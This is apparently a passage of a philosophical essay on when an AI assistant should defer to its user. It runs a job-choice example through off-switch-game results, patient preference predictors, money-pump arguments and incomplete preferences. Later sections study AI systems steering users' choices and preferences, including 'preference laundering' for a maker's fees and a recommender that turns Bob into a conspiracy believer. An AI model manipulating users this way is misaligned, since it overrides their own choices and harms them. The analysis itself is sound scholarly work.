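| Write to Mara and wait | (9, 9) | (5, 8) | (7, 8.5) |
| Accept at once | (9, 9) | (9, 3) | (9, 6) |
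| Decline at once | (5, 8) | (5, 8) | (5, 8) |

Asking is better than declining for both her career and her family. Neither asking nor accepting dominates the other, because accepting is better for her career and asking is better for her family.

Proposition 5 in the December paper generalises this. If the human is rational, deferring is never dominated, whether or not the machine is certain. If she errs, deferring is always dominated when the machine is certain, but when it is uncertain, whether deferring is dominated depends on the case. The paper treats this result as essentially equivalent to Proposition 1 and concludes that allowing unranked options solves the problem of forced comparisons.

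The equivalence is already weaker than it sounds. With one utility function, deferring to a rational human was the best thing an uncertain machine could do, but with two it is only undominated. Accepting the job in the table is also undominated, so the assistant may either write to Mara or accept without asking.

### A counterexample

Now suppose staying scores (5, 5) and the job abroad is equally likely to score (9, 3) or (3, 9). The job is never better on both scores, so Mara would stay in either case, and asking her yields (5, 5). Accepting at once yields an average of (6, 6), which is better for both her career and her family. Accepting therefore dominates asking even though Mara is rational and the assistant is uncertain, a result that Proposition 5 rules out.

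The appendix gives a one-line proof for this case. It takes the inequality from the original game, that the average of the larger of two numbers is at least the larger of their averages, and applies it to each score separately. The proof therefore concerns dominance between average scores. But the inequality applies only if asking gives Mara both the larger of the two career scores and the larger of the two family scores. If staying scores (5, 8) for career and family and the job scores (9, 3), she would have to get (9, 8). Neither option has those scores, and under the paper's own rule she gets (5, 8).

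The failure does not depend on the two-way gamble in the example. The papers use normally distributed beliefs for the machine, so suppose that staying scores 5 on everything Mara values, and that the assistant expects the job to score 6 on each value, with a standard deviation of 1 and the scores independent of each other. Mara never errs, and she accepts the job only if it is better than staying on every value.

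| Number of values | Chance she accepts | Average score if the assistant asks | Average score if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 6.08 | 6 |
| 2 | 71% | 5.91 | 6 |
| 3 | 60% | 5.77 | 6 |
| 5 | 42% | 5.54 | 6 |

With one value, asking is better, as the original theorem requires. With two or more, accepting dominates, because a job that is better overall on average will often be slightly worse in some respect, and Mara then turns it down. More uncertainty can change this. With two values, asking is no longer dominated once the standard deviation exceeds about 2.3. The authors expect machines with several utility functions to learn to defer more often, because these machines are more uncertain. That may be right when the uncertainty is large enough.

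Part of Proposition 5 does hold. Asking Mara is never worse on any score than declining, because she gives up the status quo only for something better. Accepting dominates asking exactly when the job, averaged over the cases in which she would refuse it, is at least as good as staying on every score and better on at least one. In the first example she would refuse only the (9, 3) job, which is 5 points worse for her family, so accepting does not dominate asking. In the second she would refuse both versions, which on average are a point better on each score, so accepting does dominate.

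The proposition is also correct if one option always dominates the other, whatever the human's utilities turn out to be. She then gets the larger score on every value at once, and the inequality applies. The February paper's proof covers only this situation, and the December paper says its results hold "specifically in the dominance case". The proof works with that restriction, but it leaves out the unranked options that the second utility function was introduced to handle.

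One could instead compare the moves case by case, without averaging. Leaving ties aside, deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, because whenever she would have refused, accepting does worse on some score. But in the second example accepting is not dominated either, so on this reading the assistant has no reason to defer.

The claim about an error-prone human and a machine that is certain has a similar gap. Suppose the assistant knows that staying is (5, 8) and the job is (9, 3), and that Mara will accept the job by mistake a tenth of the time. Asking then yields (5.4, 7.5) on average, which is better for her career than staying and better for her family than the job. Asking is therefore undominated, but the proposition says it never is. The claim would hold under the papers' other criterion, a version of Levi's E-admissibility, because asking comes first on neither score.

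When options are neither better nor worse than one another, the December paper says the machine "remains undecided" and takes no action. In the first example, that would mean declining the job, the only move that asking dominates.

### What Mara's choice adds

The model does not represent what happens when Mara settles an unranked choice. If it did, the counterexample and the gaps in the proof would matter little to the settling rationale. The simplest test is version two, in which the assistant knows everything. Staying is (5, 8) and the job abroad is (9, 3). Asking yields (5, 8), because she stays by default, and declining the job without asking also yields (5, 8). If the message burdens her at all, declining is better on both scores. The assistant therefore has no reason in the model to ask in the one situation where the settling rationale is supposed to apply by itself.

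Asking improves on declining only when the job is better on both scores and the assistant does not know it. In the first table, the gain is 2 points for career and half a point for family, all from the (9, 9) job. This is the evidence rationale applied to a person with more than one value.

The result in the second example depends on Mara defaulting to the status quo, but other defaults can also make asking her worse than not asking. Suppose she always took the new job when the options were unranked, and the job was equally likely to score (8, 1) or (1, 8). Asking her would then yield an average of 4.5 on each score, while declining would yield 5. If she tossed a coin in the second example, asking would yield an average of 5.5 on each score, still less than the 6 from accepting.

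Benavoli and colleagues cite research on people who settle such choices by first narrowing their options to those that no other option beats, then choosing among these by a secondary rule, often partly at random. Their own model of forced comparisons works this way, with the varying weight as the random part. On Chang's account, by contrast, a person who commits to a job gains a new reason for it. Neither paper's payoffs include such a reason, because a job has the same scores whether Mara committed to it, drifted into it or had it chosen for her.

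A designer could add a bonus to the payoff when Mara makes an unranked choice herself. Asking would then beat declining even if the assistant knew all her scores, as the settling rationale requires. In the second example, accepting would also no longer dominate if the bonus was worth more than a point on either score. But the designer would have to assume the size of the bonus, and Chang's account does not include a number for it.

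An addition of this kind would be a poor way to represent Mara's standing to decide, because a large enough gain elsewhere would always outweigh it. The December paper gives shutdown commands absolute priority over the machine's task, which would work better, but it does not apply that priority to unranked choices.

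## Whether a prediction can replace asking

Suppose the assistant has read ten years of Mara's messages and is 99% sure that she would choose the job abroad. It could ask her anyway, or accept the job for her and save her the trouble. In the off-switch game, a perfect prediction of the human's answer is as good as the answer. But if the settling rationale is right, Mara's answer also settles the choice, which no prediction can do.

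### The same prediction in both versions

In version one, the argument for relying on the prediction runs as follows.

1. One of the jobs is better for Mara, and the assistant should take that one.
2. Her answer matters only because it is evidence of which job that is.
3. The prediction is already strong evidence of the same thing.
4. So asking her can improve the decision only if the prediction is wrong.

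The job abroad was worth either 10 or −8 to Mara, so when the assistant was 99% sure she would want it, asking was worth only 0.08, before counting the burden of the message. If the assistant were instead 99% sure that she would rather stay, asking would be worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, because a mistake would lose her a job worth 10. The weak point is step 3, since an assistant with a faulty model of Mara can be confident and wrong, which was the worry about fully updated deference.

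In version two, the argument for asking does not mention evidence.

1. Neither job is better for Mara, and they are not equal.
2. Only her choosing one of them decides between them.
3. A prediction that she would choose the job abroad is not a choice she has made.
4. So the prediction decides nothing, however accurate it is.

Similarly, a perfect opinion poll does not elect anyone. Resisting this argument requires rejecting step 2, for instance by holding that Mara can only pick. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the matter is still open. A further premise, such as that Mara has standing to decide, is needed to explain why the assistant may not settle it.

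A prediction of a choice like Mara's is unlikely to be 99% accurate. Villiger (2026) points out in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that it is fairly easy to predict which of two films someone will prefer, but that a film and a play are harder to compare, and watching a film and cleaning the bathroom are harder still. People leave fewer records of choosing between such different things, and Mara may never have chosen between a career abroad and her friends before.

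### Predicting a commitment

According to Cheng, Chang objects to relying on a predicted commitment because the machine's values and the person's values diverge unless the person actually commits. Suppose the assistant predicts that Mara would put her will behind the excitement, records that excitement now counts for more with her, and accepts the job abroad. A week later, her present employer offers her an extra thousand euros to stay. The job abroad is still better according to the assistant's records, but the choice is as open for Mara as it was before, because she has not committed to anything.

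The divergence in this example arises because the assistant recorded a commitment that Mara had not made. If it had recorded only that she would probably commit to the excitement if asked, it would have described her values correctly. So the problem seems to be treating predictions as commitments, which a careful design could avoid. Chang could reply that an assistant with accurate records would have no ground for accepting the job. That is true, but it would also have no ground for declining it.

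A prediction may still help Mara choose. Villiger thinks people can reasonably skip deliberation and follow a predicted preference when their options are ranked, as when they watch a film that Netflix recommends. He sees a smaller role for AI when options are on a par. A conversation with a language model might prompt someone torn between medicine and philosophy to form a reason of her own, or she might find a reason in the model's text and adopt it. But Villiger objects that if she simply commits to whatever the model recommends, her commitment does not rest on her own will-based reasons. By this standard, the assistant could send Mara its prediction with the old messages that led to it, and she could decide whether she still endorses them. Villiger allows that if she would rather drift than commit, she can let the AI pick for her, as she might by flipping a coin.

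### Choices nobody made

Hypothetical choices seem to carry some moral weight. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious stranger can say that the stranger would have agreed, and most people would accept this as part of the justification, even though the stranger never did agree. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch argues that the principled objections to giving hypothetical consent any moral weight fail. He also separates two concerns that people have when they talk about autonomy. Nonalienation is roughly the concern that a person's life should fit her deepest values, and sovereignty is roughly the concern that she should have the final say.

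A prediction can serve nonalienation. In version one, if the assistant correctly infers that Mara would rather go and accepts the job for her, she gets a life that fits her values, although she had no say in it. In version two, both jobs fit her values, so the assistant cannot alienate her from those values by accepting either for her. Her sovereignty is still at stake, but only an actual choice by her could serve it. The appeal to hypothetical choice is therefore weakest where the settling rationale is supposed to apply.

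One could answer that Mara's character includes more than her ranking of options. Perhaps she has always taken the more adventurous option when her reasons didn't settle a choice, and a life abroad would be more recognisably hers. This would be a reason to prefer the predicted job to one picked by a coin toss, but Mara still would not have chosen it.

### Predicting what patients want

Medicine has the most developed debate about this, because many patients cannot be asked. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when key decisions must be made. A relative or other surrogate then usually has to decide as the patient would have done, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question about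 what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. More accurate predictions help answer the counterfactual question, but they are not evidence for the normative claim.

Surrogates often get the question wrong. Funer and Hempeler cite a review in which they misjudged the patient's preference in about a third of cases, and many find the responsibility distressing. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" to help them. Researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical treatments, and a statistical model would use a patient's age, sex, education, religion and similar facts to estimate what she would want. Rid and Wendler imagined doctors using the estimate in one of three ways:

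- as an aid to discussion with the family;
- as a weak default, which doctors follow unless a surrogate objects;
- as a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think that it conflicts with the patient's values.

Critics objected that a patient's demographic group is the wrong kind of evidence about her. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds with a personalised version, the P4. In its example, a 26-year-old woman, S, has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her artificially. A survey might show that most young women like her would refuse. The P4 would instead be a language model further trained on S's own emails, posts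 and health records, and perhaps on her answers to earlier questionnaires. It would estimate which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to reach the decision.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects to this proposal that the predictor is unnecessary if the patient left relevant evidence and unhelpful if she did not. But much of the evidence people leave is only indirectly relevant. S might have written thousands of messages that bear on illness and dependence without ever mentioning a feeding tube, and her husband could hardly read them all in the time available.

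### How accurate the predictions are

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) reports the first working test, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used facts that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third used richer personal information. All three predicted the participants' preferences more accurately than their partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. These were not language models, so the result supports the P4 only indirectly.

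*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) found closer agreement using a language model. Fifteen people in Singapore trained an AI agent to make resuscitation decisions for them, then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. The study was small and the researchers wrote the scenarios, so it does not tell us much about how the agent would do in a hospital.

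Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are also encouraged by a study that simulated 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is less impressive than 85% accuracy. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, for example, the simulations get 68% right.

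On the evidence rationale, none of this is nearly good enough to replace asking someone who can answer. If Mara's assistant were 70% sure that she would rather go, asking her would be worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, thirty times as much as at 99%. When a patient can't answer, the alternative is to ask her relatives, who are right about two thirds of the time, so even a mediocre predictor might be useful.

But nobody can check the predictions in the cases that matter. As Earp and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper, a patient without capacity can't confirm the prediction, and if doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she never will. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Researchers therefore have to test predictors with hypothetical scenarios on people who can still say what they want, and such tests won't show whether the predictors fail in real emergencies.

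### The objection from autonomy

In *It is not about autonomy*, Annoni (2024) objects that relying on even a perfectly accurate predictor would not respect a patient's autonomy, because respecting it takes more than delivering the right treatment. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reconstruct his main argument in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. If a doctor could respect an unconscious patient's autonomy by acting on her presumed values, a doctor could respect an awake patient's autonomy in the same way. Secretly giving a competent patient a placebo would then respect her autonomy, provided she would have preferred it. But this would obviously violate her autonomy, so acting on presumed values cannot be a way of respecting it.

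Earp and colleagues reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and takes different forms in different circumstances. A competent patient's actual decision has priority, and the deception undermines it. When no decision is possible, doctors should look for an advance directive, a document with instructions the patient gave beforehand, and then for her general values. They add that if only explicit, specific, first-person consent could respect autonomy, then advance directives would not respect it, since no document can foresee every situation, and neither would emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

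The reply seems to defeat the placebo argument. But by giving actual decisions priority, the predictor's defenders accept that a choice has an authority that a prediction lacks. If respecting people only meant giving them what they prefer, an accurate prediction would be enough for patients who are awake too. The defenders disagree with Annoni about what doctors owe a patient who can no longer choose. He does not reject predictors altogether, and suggests that using them could honour a patient's identity and relieve her relatives.

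Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for prioritizing explicit instructions, and these closely resemble the two rationales for deference. The epistemic reason is that an advance directive is direct evidence of a preference the patient formed, whereas a predictor only infers one. The normative reason comes from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". On this view, writing a directive is an act of self-determination. The epistemic reason could disappear if predictors became more reliable than old and vaguely worded documents, but the normative reason would remain.

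Buchanan and Brock's claim covers more cases than Chang's. A patient who firmly prefers to refuse resuscitation also performs an act when she signs a directive, although her options are ranked and there is no deadlock to break. Her directive has authority because the decision is hers to make, so their argument is closer to the premise about standing.

It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues say that it should identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen another. For example, a morbid fear of needles might have led her to refuse an intravenous drug that she otherwise had every reason to want. This aim is sensible, and it implies that if a patient's values favour neither of two treatments, the predictor should report that. If it always named a treatment, her family would not learn that her values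 left the choice open.

### Instructions given in advance

Suppose that last year Mara told the assistant to accept any job with more exciting work, provided the pay was no lower. On the evidence rationale, her instruction is data that loses value as it ages, so the assistant should follow its latest prediction if that is more reliable. On the settling rationale, her instruction is a choice that stands until she withdraws it. If the assistant predicts that she would decide differently today, that can be a reason to ask her, but it should still accept such a job unless she changes the instruction.

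Her instruction settles only what it covers. If she had written "put my career first, within reason", the assistant would have to interpret her, which would again be a prediction. Medical directives have the same weakness. Sim and colleagues note that people seldom revise them, partly because the forms are hard to retrieve and many people don't know that they can. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Funer and Hempeler want developers to do more to help people write and update directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of such efforts have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

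One proposal could satisfy both camps. A predictor would draft a directive while the person is still well, and she would approve or edit it. Once she approves the draft, it is her own instruction, even if the prediction behind it was poor. But this holds only if she considers the draft rather than signing it after a glance at the first page.

Mara might also delegate the decision by telling the assistant, before she boards a flight, to do whatever it thinks she would do. On the evidence rationale, this is sensible if the assistant predicts her well, but her permission doesn't improve the prediction. On the settling rationale, her permission makes a difference because she has chosen to let a prediction decide, much as two friends can agree to be bound by a coin toss. That choice is enough if what matters is her standing, but not if what matters is that she commits to a job, because she has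 chosen only a procedure and still has no will-based reason to go abroad.

Earp and colleagues make a similar point in their 2024 paper about patients who object to having their preferences inferred from sources such as social media. They argue that if using the predictor is voluntary, choosing whether to accept it is itself an act of self-determination. People's wishes about the procedure may also depend on how well it works. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Many patients had apparently valued their relatives as sources of evidence.

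### No reply

Suppose the assistant writes to Mara that it will accept the job on Friday unless she objects, and it hears nothing. On the evidence rationale, her silence is evidence that she would rather go to the extent that she would have objected if she would rather stay. Suppose the assistant was 60% sure beforehand that she would rather go, and that she would certainly object if she had read the message and would rather stay. If there is a 90% chance that she read it, her silence raises the assistant's confidence to about 94%. If the chance is only 50%, its confidence rises to 75%, and if the message never reached her, it stays at 60%.

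On the settling rationale, the assistant has to know why she didn't reply. If she read the message and deliberately let the deadline pass, she settled the matter by staying silent. If she read it but never got around to thinking about it, she drifted, which Chang considers rational though regrettable. If the message went to her spam folder, the assistant made the choice, even if she would have agreed. Rid and Wendler's weak default raises the same problem, because a surrogate who doesn't object may agree or may be too distressed to question what looks like a computer's answer.

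### When there is no time to ask

If the offer expires at midnight and Mara is under anaesthetic, the assistant has to act without her. Under the evidence rationale, it should take the job that its prediction supports, while under the settling rationale, it should look for a way to leave the choice open. If the employer allows a week to withdraw, accepting leaves it open because Mara can still decline when she wakes up.

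The two rationales have different implications when keeping the choice open would leave Mara worse off. Suppose the employer would hold the offer for another week, but the delay would leave her 0.5 worse off on the same scale as before. In version one, if the assistant is 99% sure that she would rather go, the delay is worth only 0.08 as a way of checking, so it should accept immediately. In version two, the delay would let her decide for herself, and the accuracy of the prediction doesn't affect how much that is worth. The assistant would need to know how much she cares about making this choice.

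TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025) describes the fixed order doctors usually follow. A living will comes first, then the patient's presumed wishes as relatives report them. If an acute emergency leaves no time for that, doctors act in the patient's best interests. Treating her often preserves her ability to choose later, so the settling rationale supports treatment unless she has already refused it. A fast predictor could add evidence about her wishes when no relative is available. Some patients have nobody to speak for them even when there is time to ask. In Sim and colleagues' study, six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust in that role.

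S has shown minimal recovery, so waiting is unlikely to let her make the decision herself. If her values favoured continuing or ending treatment, a good predictor might identify which. But if they favoured neither, no fact about her values could settle the dispute between her husband and parents, and a more accurate model would not help. They, or whoever has the authority, would have to make the decision as their own.

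## Changed minds, repeated choices and influence over the chooser

Unlike S, Mara can answer for herself, but she may change her answer. Suppose she tells the assistant on Monday to accept the job abroad. On Tuesday, before it has replied to the employer, she tells it to decline.

### Monday's answer and Tuesday's

In version one, the two answers are conflicting evidence about one preference. Suppose the assistant was initially 60% sure that she would rather go, and each day's answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The answers then cancel out, and the assistant is 60% sure again. Accepting is again worth 2.8, but asking a third time is worth 5.08. But if Monday's answer was less reliable, say because she sent it from a taxi and had a 30% chance of making a mistake, the assistant should now be only 28% sure that she would rather go, and should decline if it had to act without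 asking again. She may also have learned something overnight, such as that a close friend is ill. Monday's answer would then have been right at the time but of little use now.

In version two, neither answer has to be a mistake. Mara may have put her will behind the excitement on Monday, withdrawn that commitment overnight, and put her will behind her friends on Tuesday. The assistant shouldn't average the two answers, because she has no underlying ranking for the assistant to estimate. It should follow Tuesday's answer, since a person with the standing to make a choice can normally revoke it. If the assistant already accepted the job on Monday, it did nothing wrong. Mara would then face a new choice between keeping the job and withdrawing, which might break a contract.

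How long a choice should stand also depends on who relies on it. If the policymakers who set λ for donated livers changed it every few days, similar patients would get different treatment depending on the date, even if every value chosen was defensible. So the policymakers have a reason to keep one value until they formally replace it. Mara doesn't have this reason to keep her answer until an employer or a friend has made plans based on it.

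*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. On the evidence rationale, the assistant has to work out which request better reflects what she wants, and it may be the earlier one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people plan to wait for the larger of two rewards while both are distant, then take the smaller one when it is within reach.

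The settling rationale is hard to apply here because Alice's first instruction was a choice about her later choices. If her latest choice always stands, she can't bind herself, which she had a good reason to want to do, but if her first always stands, she can never change her mind. A reasonable compromise might be to let her cancel the instruction with a day's notice, since a craving would usually have passed by then.

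### How often people reverse themselves

People often reverse their choices, even over a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants completed three to five sessions of 60 choices over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, in shuffled form so that people would not remember them. Participants changed their answers to these six about 6 to 20% of the time. Their answers were most consistent when seven of the eight facts about the patients favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split.

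Keswani and colleagues conclude that the reversals were not just random noise, partly because people reversed themselves more often on difficult choices. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study measured difficulty by how close together a fitted model placed the two patients, and random errors would also cause more reversals when two options are close.

Some participants came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or working out what mattered to them. An AI system should probably ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the recorded choices could look the same in both. The researchers therefore want future studies to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. The settling rationale adds another possibility, which this experiment could not test because no real kidney depended on the answers, so nobody settled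 anything by giving them.

Choosing can also change what a person wants. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happened most often when they had weak or uncertain preferences to begin with. The wording of a question matters too. People look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same.

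So if the assistant asks Mara again on Wednesday, she may favour the job abroad partly because she named it on Monday. Her two answers would then not be independent, so on the evidence rationale their agreement should reassure the assistant less. The effect resembles what Chang describes, where a commitment creates a reason, but it can occur without any act of will, as when someone drifts into a job and comes to value it.

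Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of matching preferences, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change. This helps with Alice's case, since a rule about notice is such a standard, but leaves open what the rule should be.

### From A-plus to B to A

Even if each of Mara's choices is acceptable on its own, a series of them can end badly. The original job abroad is A, the same job with an extra thousand euros is A-plus, and staying is B. A-plus is better than A, and B is unranked against both.

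1. Mara holds the offer of A-plus.
2. She gives it up for B, which is not worse.
3. The recruiter returns with A, and she takes it. A is not worse than B.
4. She now has A, although she could have kept A-plus.

This can happen even if nobody is exploiting her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has ordered to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying and disobeying are unranked, Abraham may set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may turn back. But turning back then is worse than never having set out, because he has lost his son's trust.

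Many philosophers have used such sequences, called money pumps, to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Gustafsson (2022) defends the standard rules of rational choice this way in *Money-Pump Arguments*, though the preferences in his opening example are cyclic rather than incomplete. An academic prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a crooked dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has the first contract again and is $60 poorer.

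Mara is less vulnerable than the academic in two respects. Her preferences allow each swap but never require it, whereas the academic prefers every new contract to the last. Her losses also have a limit, while the dean can go on until the academic has no money left. Suppose the job abroad is unranked against staying at any salary from 60,000 to 80,000 euros, and the recruiter takes off a thousand each time she changes her mind and comes back. She could lose up to 20,000 euros a year, but at 59,000 staying would be better and she would refuse.

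### Refusing what is worse than an option already turned down

The argument matters for AI because some researchers infer from it that any sufficiently capable machine will have complete preferences and maximise expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, Mara would refuse A after turning down A-plus, and stay. This does not go against her preferences, because she does not prefer A to staying.

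Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows in advance which swaps it will face, and it can work backwards from the later choices to the earlier ones. If it lacks that knowledge or ability, its loss need not be the fault of its preferences.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a more general result. The agent compares whole plans, sets aside the unacceptable ones, and avoids any plan that was worse than another available plan when it set out. An agent that chooses this way never ends up with a result it could have foreseen was worse than another it could have reached. The proof also covers cases where chance affects the outcome.

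One worry is that such an agent will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. After turning down A-plus, Mara refuses A as though she ranked staying above it. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could just as well have gone to the water. When options appear that the agent had never considered, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but Petersen proves that others always remain.

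A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent settles everything at once. The objection seems more serious for deference than for avoiding losses. If an assistant picked a complete plan for Mara's career on the first day, it would lose nothing by its own standards and its preferences would still be incomplete, but it would have no reason to ask her anything on the second day.

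### Should the assistant warn, refuse or comply?

Suppose Mara has given up A-plus and now tells the assistant to accept A. In version one, she has made a mistake, unless her preferences or the facts have changed. If staying is at least as good as A-plus, and A is at least as good as staying, then A must be at least as good as A-plus, which it isn't. The assistant should point this out and ask which answer she stands by.

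In version two, there may be nothing wrong with any of her choices, but the assistant should still warn her. She may have forgotten the earlier offer, and the recruiter might restore the thousand euros if she asked. If the assistant can see that a lower offer is likely to follow, it would be even better to warn her before she gives up A-plus, when she can still avoid the loss.

If Mara has heard the warning and still wants A, the assistant should comply. A-plus is no longer available, A is not worse than staying in her current job, and refusing would take the choice away from her. *Rational choice*, by Ahmed, suggests a stricter standard, under which a pattern of choices is rational only if the person would have chosen every result it allows directly from all the possible results. Mara's pattern fails because she would never choose A with A-plus on the list. But even if that makes her irrational,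 it does not follow that her assistant may overrule her.

There is also a practical reason not to design the assistant to refuse Mara's orders when they break Thornley's rule. Suppose her present employer unexpectedly closes on Wednesday, leaving her only A and unemployment. Both are worse than A-plus, so the rule would forbid both. Thornley's conditions exclude this case because they require her to have foreseen the closure, but real assistants and their users will not always meet those conditions.

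The rule is more useful when the assistant makes the choices. If Mara has told it to book either Lisbon or Barcelona, it might switch from one to the other and then back at a higher price. Mara made none of those choices, so the assistant can't defend the loss by citing her authority. It should keep track of the options it has given up and, where it can, refuse any that are worse than those.

### Influencing her answer

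So far the assistant has only listened to Mara, but its messages can affect her choice. It might describe the job abroad first, add photographs of the city and mention her friends in the last line.

In version one, this can destroy the information that makes asking worthwhile. With the original payoffs, asking an error-free Mara was worth 6 and accepting without asking was worth 2.8. If there is a 50% chance that the message makes her say yes whatever she prefers, asking is worth only 4.4, halfway between the two. If the message always makes her say yes, asking is worth 2.8, the same as accepting without asking. An assistant trying to learn a fixed preference therefore has a reason of its own not to steer her.

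Some influence can make answers more informative. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to get people to express their preferences in the form a learning system assumes. For example, if the assistant treats Mara's answer as a judgement about the next ten years, telling her so before she replies would help. This is harmless as long as it affects only how she expresses her preference.

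In version two, the case against steering is harder to make. Neither job is worse for Mara, so the assistant does not leave her worse off by steering her towards one of them. Steering also cannot hide a ranking of the jobs, because her answer was not going to reveal one. She may even commit wholeheartedly to the job the assistant favoured. The settling rationale, as stated so far, does not explain what would be wrong with this. It needs the further requirement that the choice be her own.

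The evidence rationale has a similar gap if the assistant can change her preferences as well as her answers. Suppose the assistant's maker earns a fee from recruiters, and for six months the assistant shows Mara cheerful stories about people who moved abroad. After that she really would rather go, and an assistant that serves her current preference should accept the job for her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering", because the system's aims become the user's preferences.

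### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this problem. In the standard model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, a machine acts in steps and a fixed reward function scores each step. In their version, the reward function changes as the person changes, and the machine's actions can cause that change. In their example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Showing them turns him into a believer or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. His reward function scores these actions differently in each state.

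| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his ordinary state and the system acts three times. If it always does nothing, he scores each step at 10, for a total of 30. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, he scores the first step at −100, but he then believes them and scores the next two steps at 100 each, for a total of 100. A system that maximises the total of these scores will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he hated the idea at the start.

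The result depends on which of Bob's values do the scoring.

| Values used to score all three steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Those he has at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods implicitly use one of these rows. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first, because users click on what they want at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can resemble the last, because people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

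Using Bob's initial values fails in other cases, though it looks safest in this one. If he had started as a believer, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later began to doubt. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there.

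Shortening the planning horizon does not solve the problem in general either. Over two steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20, so a system that looked only two steps ahead would do nothing. But a system that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to serve clickbait, because users lose trust in it only later.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when tired and welcomes them once she is energised. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of what happens to Bob, although the two cases are mathematically identical.

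The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each can either reward undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful. The most cautious allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. In Bob's case, this leaves only doing nothing, because his ordinary self objects to any exposure. It rules out nudging Diana for the same reason.

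### What makes the choice hers

This model gives a person a complete set of numbers in every state, so it does not quite fit version two, where Mara has no ranking until she commits. We can still apply it to Mara as she would be after each commitment. Suppose that after committing to the excitement she would score the job abroad 10 and staying 0, and after committing to her friends she would score staying 8 and the job abroad 0. A system that maximised her later satisfaction would steer her abroad for the extra 2 points. Her present reasons do not support that, because they favour neither commitment.

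The cautious objective does better. If the baseline is a neutral question that Mara is equally likely to answer either way, steering her abroad is worse by the values of the Mara who committed to her friends, and steering her home is worse by the values of the other Mara, so the objective rules out both. But it also allows the assistant to toss a coin, since that gives each job the same even chance as the neutral question, so it doesn't require that Mara make the choice herself.

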